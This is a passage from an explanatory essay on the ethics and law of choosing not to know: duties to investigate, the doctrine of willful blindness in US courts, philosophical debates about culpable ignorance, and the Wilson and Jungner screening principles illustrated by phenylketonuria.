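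It seems obvious that Claire ought to find out. Smith uses another example to reject one possible explanation, that she would then fulfil a weightier duty. Two friends ask Devon to look after their pets, a cat and a goldfish, and each friend has somebody else who could do it equally well. Breaking a promise to look after the cat would be worse than breaking one to look after the goldfish, but that gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. Smith concludes that fulfilling a duty one has created has no positive moral value, although breaking it has negative value. If the same holds for Claire, finding out is no better than not finding out, and she has no duty to do so.

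Swenson replies that the two cases differ. If Claire lays off Max without checking, she falls short of an ideal of justice, which is regrettable even if she has followed the rules, whereas there is nothing to regret if Devon looks after the goldfish. Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, objects that Swenson does not say what makes an act regrettable, and that Swenson's account offers no guidance when an investigation might give the wrong answer.

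Lee-Stronach's own solution is to consider Claire's confidence as well as her beliefs. She may have no belief about who is less productive and still be about 50% confident that it is Max. Laying off the wrong person scores −1 and laying off the right person scores 0. She can expect about −0.5 if she does not investigate and about −0.01 if she investigates with 99% accuracy. So she ought to investigate, even though fulfilling a duty never scores above zero. This is the same calculation as for the ship, with moral values in place of the owner's profits. A 5% chance that the ship is unsound is enough to give the owner a duty to inspect it, even if he does not believe it is unsound.

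This seems a better answer than Swenson's, but it does not work for a person who is completely certain. An owner who sees no chance that his ship is unsound will see no value in inspecting it. Clifford's owner has more or less talked himself into that certainty by the time the ship sails, so the duty has to apply earlier, while he still has doubts.

People who feel sure usually also know they could be wrong. In an example from Smith's *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, Brad, a physician's assistant, is sure he remembers how to give a migraine drug and injects it without reading the label. He has confused two drugs, and the patient loses her arm. Smith thinks Brad should have checked the label however sure he felt, because checking would have taken no effort and he knew how much was at stake.

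A person who has failed to look still has to decide what to do. Smith imagines a gunman who gives an academic, Linda, one minute to inspect two handguns and find out which is loaded. She must then fire one of them at a student, or the gunman will shoot everyone in the room. Linda is flustered and does not inspect them. All she knows is that one type of gun misfires slightly more often, so she picks that one, and it kills the student. Smith thinks Linda should have inspected the guns, but that once the minute was up she was right to choose as she did. If the duty to act well depended on what she would have known after looking, she could not have used it to decide, because she hadn't looked.

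### Caution when the question stays open

Clifford's shipowner is uncertain about a fact, the condition of his ship. People can also be uncertain about what is right, such as whether it is wrong to kill a certain kind of animal. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that if someone knows that she does not know whether a creature has significant moral status, she should not kill it unless she has a morally weighty reason.

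Guerrero argues partly from the principle, which Hartford quotes, that people have to inquire more carefully as the moral stakes rise. If an inquiry leaves the question open, a person can still compare the two mistakes she might make. Suppose she wants to eat an animal but cannot tell whether it matters morally. If she spares it and it doesn't matter, she misses a meal, but if she kills it and it does matter, she has done a very serious wrong for the sake of a meal. So she has a reason not to kill it even if she thinks it probably does not matter.

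The same reasoning is less convincing when holding back also has a significant downside. Clifford's emigrants hope for a better life abroad, and they may lose that chance if the ship stays in port. On the figures above, when no inspection is possible, sailing is worth 4.5 and staying is worth 0, so a strict rule of "don't know, don't sail" would make things worse. Guerrero's exception for weighty reasons allows for this in principle, but the owner would have to judge whether his own reasons were weighty enough, which he is badly placed to do if he profits from sailing.

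### How much looking is enough

Hartford doubts that a duty to find out can be both strong enough for individual cases and light enough to live with. In one of her examples, Bob's factory releases large amounts of waste. He clearly ought to investigate how it affects the people living nearby, and he knows roughly where to look. But people often have no idea that anything is at stake. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, discusses Hartford's case of Samuel, who buys potatoes in South Africa in 1958. He does not know that prisoners grow them under brutal conditions, or that there is anything about potatoes worth checking. If Samuel has a duty to discover such things, he faces the same endless list of things to check as Lynch's shopper with the toothbrush.

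Good's theorem applies only to free information, so it does not establish such a duty. When looking has a cost, the calculation supports looking again only while the next look is worth more than it costs. Suppose each inspection of the ship catches 80% of the faults that would sink her and raises no false alarms, and that different inspectors miss different things. The first inspection is worth 4, the second adds 0.8 and the third adds 0.16. If each one costs 0.5, the owner should pay for two and then sail.

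This works for Bob and the shipowner, who can name the hazard and roughly estimate its size. Samuel cannot do the calculation because he does not know what to put in it. Gwen Bradford proposes a rule that makes the effort a person owes proportional to the stakes, but it is similarly hard for Samuel to apply if he cannot tell what the stakes are.

Pongiglione would look first at the quality of the information that exists, and only then at the effort needed to get it. In 1959 a widely reported boycott made the treatment of the potato workers public. Samuel could hardly have known about this treatment in 1958, but by 1960 he could reasonably be expected to know, even if he still hadn't thought to ask. Pongiglione also thinks that ordinary citizens need not know what only an expert could understand and interpret.

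In *The Obligation to Know*, Vanderheiden (2016) argues that although citizens cannot respond to every call for help, they are not justified in refusing to hear any of them. He holds that they have a limited obligation to inform themselves and others about their part in harmful social practices. Pongiglione reports that Vanderheiden assigns the more demanding obligations to collectives such as states and firms, which are better able to gather and process information.

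Smith suggests another kind of limit with the example of Daria, who could learn about the candidates in an election from a radio programme, a televised debate or a newspaper. She is obliged to use only one of these sources. She ought to watch the debate, which is the most informative, but if she misses it, she ought to read the newspaper.

Some of these limits apply better to citizens than to shipowners. Samuel can wait for journalists to investigate potato farms, but nobody will know the condition of the ship's hull until the owner has it inspected. The owner cannot use the lack of good information as an excuse, because he was the one who should have produced it. The same is true of Bob and of the landlord with the boiler.

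Hartford's objection is therefore much stronger against a general duty to know about the world than against a duty to check one's own ship. Samuel makes a tiny contribution to a great many possible harms, and he has to eat something. The shipowner has one ship, he already has doubts about it, and he can cancel the voyage if he would rather not pay for an inspection. A landlord is in between, because she has wiring and a roof to check as well as a boiler. But she can start with the checks that prevent the most harm for their cost, and she can do enough without checking everything.

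### When it can be better not to look

Information can have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a free summary of the novel's plot. The summary would spoil the novel. Similarly, a free predictive test may bring years of dread to a person at risk of Huntington's disease, so Good's theorem does not imply that she should take it.

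Some exceptions to the theorem seem to involve no hidden cost like this, contrary to what Wheeler calls Bayesian "lore". One comes from attitudes to risk. Ahmed and Salow discuss a lottery in which someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people would rather have a certain $1 million than a ticket that pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11, $1 million on numbers 12 to 100 and nothing on number 1. Many of these people would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million.

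Suppose these people can learn, before they choose, whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is higher, their choice makes no difference. If it is 11 or lower, both problems become a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Taking the certain million would go against their original preference in the second problem, and taking the gamble would go against their original preference in the first. So in one of the two problems, they would rather not find out.

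Expected-value theory rules out this pair of preferences, but some decision theorists consider it reasonable, and Ahmed and Salow do not take sides. Even if it is reasonable, it would not justify the shipowner in refusing a free and perfect inspection. With the inspection, the outcome is just as good if the ship is sound and far better if she is not, so he should want it for the passengers' sake whatever his attitude to risk. The exception matters only for information that leaves some of the risk in place, as most real inspections do.

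*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also does not always hold for people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. This is awkward for Lee-Stronach, who models Claire's confidence as a range from 40% to 60%. But an investigation that is 99% accurate would be very valuable to Claire anywhere in that range, so she still has a duty to investigate.

The theorem can also fail when other people react to what you know or to the fact that you looked. In one of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If she expected you to look out of the window before choosing, she put $1 in the black box. If not, she put $2 in the white one. You think the two are equally likely, so the white box is worth $1 on average and the black box 50 cents. The view from the window tells you nothing useful. But if you look, you will conclude that she expected you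 to, and you will take the black box. By your present estimate that box is worth less, so you do better if you don't look.

In shipping, people react to knowledge in more ordinary ways. If the inspector finds rot, the crew may refuse to sail and the insurer may cancel the policy, so an owner who foresees this may prefer not to call the inspector. These reactions explain why an inspection is bad for him, but they do not justify his ignorance, because the crew and the insurer would only be protecting themselves from a danger he had no right to impose on them. It would be different if people were likely to use the finding to hurt someone, which is the worry about dangerous knowledge. If the law held owners liable only for faults they knew about, the owner would gain even more by leaving the ship uninspected.

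## Whether choosing ignorance is as blameworthy as acting with knowledge

American criminal courts treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as though he knew it, which reduces the advantage of not looking. Lawyers call such a person willfully blind, and courts usually justify the rule by saying that he is as culpable as someone who knows. Some philosophers think he is equally culpable only in certain cases, while others argue that ignorance excuses most of the people who act from it.

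### How courts came to treat avoidance as knowledge

Thomas Aquinas discussed the problem in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, which Wieland cites as an early source of the concept. Aquinas held that ignorance does not excuse a person who wanted to be ignorant, whether to have an excuse for sinning or to avoid being held back from it. He called this affected ignorance and thought it could even make a sin worse, because someone who accepts ignorance in order to sin more freely must be set on sinning.

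English judges were applying a similar rule by the nineteenth century. In a classic example, an innkeeper stays out of his back room so that he does not see the gambling he believes is going on there.

The leading American decision is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger called Ray offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it didn't sound right to him. Jewell took the job, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. Jewell said he had not known it was there. Before setting off, he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an unexplained gap but did not investigate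 it.

The trial judge told the jury that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. These two reasons do not fit together very well. If being nearly certain is a way of knowing, Jewell may simply have known about the marijuana, and the claim of equal culpability is unnecessary. If he did not know, the conviction depends entirely on that claim.

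The majority took the linguistic argument from the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows that a fact exists if she is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless she actually believes that it does not exist. The drafters meant the section to address willful blindness, although it does not mention avoiding knowledge. It covers existing facts, such as what is in a car, but not the future results of a person's actions.

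Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. He accepted the Code's definition but thought the jury had heard a looser one. He gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may decide to carry it home without finding out what is in it, but he is innocent unless he has reason to think it contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that when a statute requires knowledge, judges may not replace it with another state of mind, even an equally blameworthy one.

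Kennedy lost the same argument 35 years later, as the only dissenter in the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011). A company called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB, then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents without telling him that it was a copy. The court set out two requirements for willful blindness. The person must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court meant these requirements to go beyond recklessness. *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (Arner, 2011) explains that it rejected a lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk". Kennedy pointed out that someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not (quoted in Blackman, 2011, *Willful Blindness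 and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*).

This was a civil patent case, but criminal courts have since cited it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Deliberate Ignorance*, last updated in August 2026, has much the same two parts. It tells jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant really believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The court has approved a version of the instruction for a defendant who knew that some condominium ceilings very probably contained asbestos and avoided finding out.

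Some US federal appeals courts require prosecutors to show that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence, but the Ninth Circuit does not. *How to theorise about the criminal law* (Webster, 2021) reports an argument that, in England and Wales, willful ignorance may count only as evidence that the defendant actually knew.

### The case for equal culpability, and its limits

The claim that choosing ignorance is as blameworthy as acting with knowledge is most plausible when the person is powerful and could easily get the information. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the head of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the subject again. If he had known about the fraud and let it continue, he would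 have put the company's interests ahead of the law and of the people who breathe the fumes. He does the same by refusing the investigation, and it is hard to see why arranging not to be told should count in his favour.

There is also a philosophical argument that knowledge as such matters less than lawyers suppose. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen describes a man named Dorfman who buys arsenic to poison his wife. The chemist is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman has no good grounds for believing that the powder is arsenic, and therefore doesn't know that it is. But it is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman is surely as much to blame as a poisoner who bought from an honest chemist. However, he is confident that he is killing somebody, while the car executive only suspects a fraud, so the example does not settle whether a suspicion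 can be as bad.

Any claim that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge must also specify whom the ignorant person is being compared with. Sarch considers requiring only that he be as culpable as the least culpable person who could be guilty of the same crime. Suppose a secretary's boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. She knows what she is doing, but the pressure leaves her with little blame. A slightly lazy accountant who misses a client's fraud might easily be as much to blame as she is, so under this test a court could convict him of knowingly helping. Sarch therefore compares two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, except that one knows the crucial fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. On the broadest version of the thesis, which most federal courts seem to accept, the willfully ignorant person is always at least as culpable.

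The claim that choosing ignorance is as blameworthy as acting with knowledge is probably too strong. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), describe a stranger who offers tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home. He won't say what is inside, but when they hesitate, he assures them that some of the suitcases are empty. If there are three tourists and two empty suitcases, each tourist thinks hers is probably empty. Husak and Callender think that all three are still willfully ignorant if they choose not to look, so the Model Penal Code is wrong to require a high probability. But this makes it harder to argue that the willfully ignorant are as blameworthy as those who know. A tourist who ran the same one-in-three risk with a suitcase she couldn't open would merely be reckless. If the tourist who could have looked is as blameworthy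 as a smuggler who knows, then declining to look must account for the whole difference in blame between recklessness and knowledge.

Husak and Callender found almost nobody who had tried to show that choosing ignorance is as blameworthy as acting with knowledge. The best attempt they found rests on the claim that no honest person would refuse to find out the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. They agree, but reply that not all dishonest people are equally culpable. They also suspect that many willfully ignorant defendants are less culpable than knowing ones, because the courier is usually the one with the chance to stay ignorant, while the people who organise the shipment and take most of the profit know what is in it.

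They add that equal culpability would not be enough for a conviction. Many people think an assassin whose bullet misses is as bad as one whose bullet hits, but a court may not convict the one who missed of murder, because the statute requires a death. By the same reasoning, a court may not convict someone of knowing possession if he did not know. This is also Kennedy's objection, and it is a good one against judges who stretch a statute. A legislature could answer it by adding willful ignorance to the statute, which Sarch thinks would be justified only where the culpability is the same in kind and degree.

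### A reckless act plus a breach of duty

Sarch tries to say when it is the same. In his view, a willfully ignorant person does two things wrong. She runs a risk that she has no right to run, and she breaches a duty to inform herself reasonably about it. If the breach is culpable enough, the two wrongs together make her as culpable as someone who acts with knowledge. Otherwise she is only reckless. (Webster gives the exact wording, which requires "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself".)

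Suppose, using invented numbers, that a landlord who knows her boiler is leaking and says nothing scores 10 for culpability, while one who thinks there is a 40% chance of a leak and lets her tenant stay scores 4. If the second landlord refuses a free check because she would rather not know, her refusal might add 6, making her as culpable as the first. If she instead puts the check off for a week to look after her dying father, the delay might add 1. She would still have chosen to stay ignorant for that week, but she would be less culpable than the landlord who knows.

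Courts already give some weight to reasons like the father's illness. In a case about a woman who drove a car with drugs in it, the Ninth Circuit said that a judge could, but did not have to, tell the jury to acquit her of deliberate avoidance if she had failed to investigate out of concern for safety. Under Sarch's proposal, the jury would have to consider how bad the breach was.

If culpability can be added up like this, a prosecutor might try to make up for missing knowledge with the defendant's affairs or unpaid taxes. Sarch excludes these by requiring the added culpability to be of the same kind. This seems reasonable in the landlord's case, because her refusal and her decision to leave the tenant in the house both show disregard for the same person's safety. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a critical reply, asks what exactly a person must foresee when she chooses not to find out. Gideon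 Yaffe has offered a mathematical model of culpability as an alternative, though Sarch, in *Ignorance Lost*, thinks that it implicitly relies on the same kind of addition. Husak and Callender's complaint that nobody can adequately measure degrees of culpability also still applies. A jury can probably recognise the extremes, but the 6 and the 1 above are made up, and nobody knows how to replace them with real figures.

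### The person who would have stopped

Suppose the landlord with the sick tenant is decent in most ways. If a technician told her about a leak, she would move the tenant out that night. She does not call a technician because she dreads having to move the tenant.

The legal scholars David Luban and Alan Michaels both hold that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if she would have gone ahead even with the knowledge. Luban contrasts foxes with ostriches. A fox has already decided to do wrong and stays ignorant to prepare his defence. An ostrich is a weaker character who hides from a choice she does not want to face. If she would have stopped had she known, she is less culpable than someone who knows and carries on. Aquinas makes a similar point about a man who wants to kill his enemy, shoots at what he takes for a stag, and hits the enemy. The man's ignorance does little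 to excuse him, because he would have been glad to kill his enemy knowingly.

Sarch rejects the test of whether a landlord would have been willing to poison her tenant knowingly, although that willingness does seem to matter. He rejects it partly because of his general theory of criminal culpability. As Webster describes it, people are culpable for the disregard they show in what they actually do, and a willingness to do something worse does not add to their culpability. So a landlord's willingness to leave her tenant beside a known leak cannot make her as culpable as a landlord who did so.

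Another problem with the test is that it is most lenient towards the people who are most tempted not to look. The landlord avoids the technician precisely because she would act on bad news, and the shipowner was in much the same position. A landlord who would do nothing about a leak has less reason to avoid hearing of one, except to be able to deny it later. The first landlord's conscience is to her credit, but by avoiding the technician she kept it from protecting the tenant. The test is also very hard to apply, because almost anyone in court would say that she would have stopped.

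Wieland proposes instead that a willfully ignorant person is as blameworthy as a knowing one whenever their motives are equally bad. His earlier discussion of willful ignorance includes a case from the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in which a mother does not ask how her son, a drug dealer, can afford to give her expensive presents. Wieland thinks the most natural reading is that she loves him and cannot bear to know, though she might just like the presents. If love is her motive, she is no worse than a mother who knows and keeps quiet out of love, and probably better than one who does so for the presents. Similarly, a landlord who avoids a check to save on repairs is as bad as one who ignores a known leak for the same reason, whatever the first landlord would have done if a technician had told her about a leak.

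Sarch replies that criminal law generally ignores motives in deciding guilt. That argument is stronger for courts than for blame, and even courts consider motives in sentencing. But people can have good reasons for not knowing, which complicates both kinds of judgement. Deborah Hellman gives the examples of a defence lawyer who suspects that her client is lying and a doctor who suspects that a patient is exaggerating his pain. Both may do their jobs better if they don't investigate, but hardly any landlord would have such a reason for not checking a possible gas leak.

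### Tracing ignorance back to an earlier wrong

All these writers assume that a willfully ignorant person is to blame for something, but they disagree about how much. The opposing view starts from the common idea that people who do not realise they are doing wrong have an excuse, unless their ignorance is their own fault.

*Culpable Ignorance* (Holly Smith, 1983) gives the classic account of what it might mean for ignorance to be a person's own fault. In Smith's example, a doctor unwittingly damages a premature baby's eyesight. If he is to blame, it is because of an earlier "benighting act", leaving his medical journal unread. But suppose a colleague was just as careless in leaving the same issue unread and never had a premature baby to treat. The doctor who did the damage was trying to help the baby, so perhaps he is to blame only for not reading the journal, and was unluckier than his colleague.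 Most philosophers think that blame for ignorance carries over to what a person does because of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Smith among the few who question this.

Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2004) asked what makes someone culpable for the benighting act itself. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

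1. A person is to blame for a wrong she does in ignorance only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. Nobody can choose at will what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, and she is to blame for that.
3. She is directly to blame for an act or omission only if she was consciously aware at the time that it was wrong, all things considered.
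4. If she was not aware that the earlier act was wrong, she did that in ignorance too, and premise 1 applies to it.
5. So blame for an ignorant wrong must go back to an act that she performed while knowing that she should not. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. If there was no such act, she is not to blame.
6. All this applies equally when she knows the facts and does not realise that what she is doing is wrong.

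Suppose a landlord has never had her boiler checked because she does not know that boilers can leak carbon monoxide. She does not know this because she threw away a safety leaflet that came with her junk mail, which she does not read because it has never contained anything important. She never thought "I ought not to do this". On the argument above, she is not to blame if carbon monoxide poisons her tenants.

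With its premise about moral ignorance, the argument may excuse a man who hurts a woman for insulting him, if he grew up in a society where everyone believes that men may do this and he believes it too. Rosen extends the argument to someone who realises that her act is morally wrong but thinks that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality, since she is ignorant of what she has most reason to do. A landlord who thinks "it's wrong to leave him there, but my savings matter more" would have an excuse, provided that she believed this and hadn't come to believe it by knowingly doing something wrong.

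Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame for ignorant wrongs much less often than we think, because few such wrongs go back to a moment when the person knowingly acted against their better judgement. Rosen concludes that we can never tell with any confidence whether someone is to blame, even in our own case, and so should suspend judgement. One of his worries is that people who seem to act against their better judgement may have changed their minds for a moment. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who falsified data. Poehlman told a court that altering the data had come to seem right to him, because people in his laboratory depended on his grants for their salaries. If that was true, he was not acting against his better judgement.

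This argument is hard to dismiss because it only takes views that people already hold and applies them consistently. We excuse a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because somebody else switched the labels, and most of us think it unfair to blame people for failing to do what they had no way of knowing they should do.

### Replies to the regress

Rosen's claim that we can never identify akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) is the easiest part of his argument to reject. FitzPatrick describes eating his third bowl of ice cream in a week while knowing that he should not, given his cholesterol. People often feel guilty even as they act, which is good evidence that they have not persuaded themselves that the act is acceptable. But as FitzPatrick admits, this only justifies blaming people who really did act against their judgement. Rosen's argument still excuses everyone else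 who did wrong, including many people whose moral views are terrible.

A more damaging reply is that if people are to blame only for what they consciously think is wrong at the time, then anyone, including the willfully ignorant, can escape blame by not thinking about it. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy find this implausible. Zimmerman answers that a belief a person is not thinking about cannot be part of her reason for acting. This seems wrong, because someone who decides to go to the park for a break may be thinking only about the break and still be going partly because she believes that the park is pleasant and that her friends will be there. Likewise, a landlord can believe all along that she ought to have the boiler checked, even if she is thinking only about the rent when she decides not to.

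A person may be blameworthy even if she doesn't believe she is doing wrong. Alexander Guerrero argues that she can be to blame for going ahead with an act that she admits might well be wrong. If he is right, most willfully ignorant people can be blamed, because by definition they suspect something. A landlord could suspect a leak without suspecting that she is acting wrongly, but few landlords in that position could be in much doubt that they are.

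FitzPatrick's own solution also covers people who suspect nothing. He describes Mr. Potter, a powerful businessman who ruins people by ruthless methods that he considers acceptable. According to FitzPatrick, Potter is to blame for his ignorance if he had the ability and opportunity to learn better but failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity, even if he does not realise that these are vices. Neil Levy objects that we cannot reasonably expect Potter to correct himself because, given what he believes, he has no reason to. When somebody criticises his methods, he honestly thinks the criticism is not worth his time.

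Levy's point is persuasive about someone who has never had reason to doubt, but less so about Potter, who has presumably met some of the people he ruined. The point would also excuse arrogant people more readily than modest ones, because arrogant people see less reason to question their own judgement.

Elizabeth Harman argues against the premise that moral ignorance excuses. She holds that to be blameworthy, a person must know what she is doing to other people but need not know that it is wrong. A slaveholder who sees that his slaves suffer and thinks it does not matter is not excused by that belief, because he is to blame for not caring about their suffering. Other philosophers who base blame on a lack of concern for others cite Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim although he believes that he is doing wrong. If blame depended on a person's own moral verdict, Huck would deserve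 it. But most readers think that he deserves credit, because he responds to Jim as a person.

The slaveholder's defenders point out that he grew up among people who all kept slaves. Moody-Adams replies that no culture can take away the ability to question its practices, since anyone who understands a sentence can also form its negation. Wieland quotes Levy's answer that being able to say "a world without slavery is possible" is not the same as having a reason to take it seriously. One account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* allows for this by considering how hard it was for the person to show the right concern. So a slaveholder in ancient Athens could still be to blame, though less than someone who held the same views today.

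### Three landlords

Suppose three landlords let houses with leaking boilers, and in each house a tenant is seriously ill by the end of the winter. Anna's tenant complains of headaches, but Anna does not call a technician because she does not want to know. Beth never thinks about her boiler, although she should. Carol looks at hers, sees no rust and decides it is fine.

| | Anna suspects and looks away | Beth never thought about it | Carol looked carelessly |
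|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit's jury instruction | Counts as knowing if she thought a leak highly probable | Does not count as knowing | Does not count as knowing |
| Sarch | As culpable as if she knew, if her breach of duty was bad enough | Less culpable than if she knew | Usually less culpable than if she knew |
| Rosen and Zimmerman | To blame only if she was aware that she ought to check | To blame only if an earlier, knowing wrong led to her ignorance | To blame only if she was aware that a glance was not enough, or did an earlier knowing wrong |
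| FitzPatrick | To blame | To blame if a vice explains why she never thought of it and she could have known better | To blame if a vice explains her carelessness and she could have known better |
| Lack of concern | To blame | Depends on why it never occurred to her | To blame so far as her carelessness shows indifference |

Nearly everyone blames Anna, but for different reasons, and small changes to her story would change some of the verdicts. If she thought a leak was 30% likely, the jury instruction would not cover her, though Sarch would still call her willfully ignorant. If she told herself that tenants always complain and that nobody could expect a landlord to follow up every headache, Rosen and Zimmerman might excuse her. That is hard to accept, because people make excuses like these when they would rather not find out.

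Philosophers disagree most about Beth. Rosen and Zimmerman will usually excuse her. Those who look for a lack of concern ask why the boiler never crossed her mind. They will blame her if she thinks of her tenants only as a source of rent, but may not if she spent the winter at her daughter's hospital bed. Sarch describes a similar case, in which a host should realise that the salad dressing might contain seafood, to which one of her guests is allergic. She dislikes him, and this subconsciously keeps the possibility out of her mind. Sarch regards this as negligence rather than willful ignorance, but argues that in some such cases courts should treat a negligent person as if she had been reckless.

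However, concern for others does not explain every judgement about people like Beth. A babysitter who is very fond of a child might forget his allergy and give him something that makes him ill. Many people would blame her, and it would be odd to insist that she secretly didn't care. Her blame is also hard to explain on FitzPatrick's account if she is not generally lazy or careless and just forgot on this occasion.

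Carol's blameworthiness depends largely on what she thought of her own inspection. If she honestly believed that a leaking boiler would look rusty, she made a mistake about boilers, and Rosen and Zimmerman would ask whether she had ever knowingly passed up a chance to learn better. If she knew that a glance proved nothing, her case is much closer to Anna's. Existing doctrine doesn't deal well with a landlord who knowingly makes do with a glance but isn't trying to stay ignorant. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that if courts let willful ignorance substitute for knowledge because the two are equally culpable, consistency requires them to do the same for the worst kinds of reckless ignorance. Sarch would include people who repeatedly and recklessly keep themselves ignorant, as Carol would if she settled for a glance every winter.

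Jewell's own search was somewhat careless. According to a federal agent, he said that he had searched the car and found nothing, so he assumed that the people at the border would find nothing either. An honest search would have included the gap in the trunk. The dissenters worried that a jury might convict a man like him just because a reasonable person would have searched harder, which would punish carelessness as though it were knowledge. The current instruction guards against this by excluding careless people and anyone who really believed that there was nothing to find. But it also protects a landlord who takes a quick look hoping to be reassured, as long as she manages to believe that nothing is wrong.

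## The claim that screening is owed only when the result can be acted on

Anna, Beth and Carol were each responsible for the boiler they failed to check. By contrast, a health service considering whether to test every baby for a rare disease did not cause the disease, has no reason to suspect any particular baby, and is not responding to a concern the parents have raised. The usual view in medicine is that it owes people screening only if it can do something useful with the results.

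### The Wilson and Jungner principles

The standard statement of this view is a report that the World Health Organization commissioned from Max Wilson, a doctor at the British health ministry, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, proposed ten principles for deciding whether to look for a disease in people who seem well. In shortened form:

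1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. There is an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a latent or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. There is a suitable test.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost is reasonable in relation to other medical spending.
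10. The search is a continuing process and does not happen only once.

Wilson and Jungner called the second principle "perhaps the most important", for a moral reason. Doctors must above all avoid doing harm, and someone who learns she has a condition that early treatment does not help gains nothing and may be worse off. So there must be a treatment that works better when started earlier than it otherwise would be. They gave the example of lung cancer, where chest X-rays could find tumours before patients noticed anything. In at least one survey, though, those patients did little or no better than patients who had gone to a doctor with symptoms.

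The epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland soon put the moral point more strongly. They argued that a doctor whose patient asks for help does the best she can and is not to blame for gaps in medical knowledge, but a doctor who approaches healthy people needs "conclusive evidence" that looking for the disease will change its course for a substantial share of them (quoted in *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora’s box closed?*). On this view, a health service that starts screening becomes responsible for its effects on people, much as the landlord is for her boiler.

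Many organisations have since rewritten the list. Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 versions, including the original, and condensed their 367 principles into 12. The later versions put much more emphasis on how a programme is run. They are also stricter about results. Wilson and Jungner asked for an accepted treatment, while the condensed list calls for a response that improves outcomes and good evidence that the programme's overall benefit outweighs its harms. The original ten remain in use, and *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* (2025), from the International Society for Neonatal Screening, uses them as its framework.

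*Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner* (Sturdy, Miller and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody applying the principles still has to judge how much weight each harm and benefit deserves. A trial can estimate how many needless operations a programme causes for each life it saves, but it can't determine what number is acceptable.

### Phenylketonuria

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. According to *Showing Value in Newborn Screening* (Grosse, 2015), as many as 95% of people with PKU used to develop severe to profound intellectual disability, though a later study put the figure for untreated people at about 80%. Most of them spent their lives in institutions.

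The treatment for PKU came before the screening. In Birmingham around 1950, the mother of a badly affected girl called Sheila insisted that doctors at the children's hospital find a way to help her, and they developed a diet low in phenylalanine. Howell (2021), in *Ethical Issues Surrounding Newborn Screening*, recounts that the diet helped Sheila but that the doctors concluded it had to start very early. A newborn with PKU looks healthy, and by the time symptoms appear, the brain is already damaged.

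In 1960 the American microbiologist Robert Guthrie developed a cheap test that needed only a few drops of dried blood. He tried it on 3,118 residents of a state institution in New York and found that 21 had PKU. Most US states began testing newborns between 1963 and 1967. In California, finding a child with PKU cost about $2,500 and ten years of the diet cost about $8,000, while 30 years in an institution would have cost an expected $162,000.

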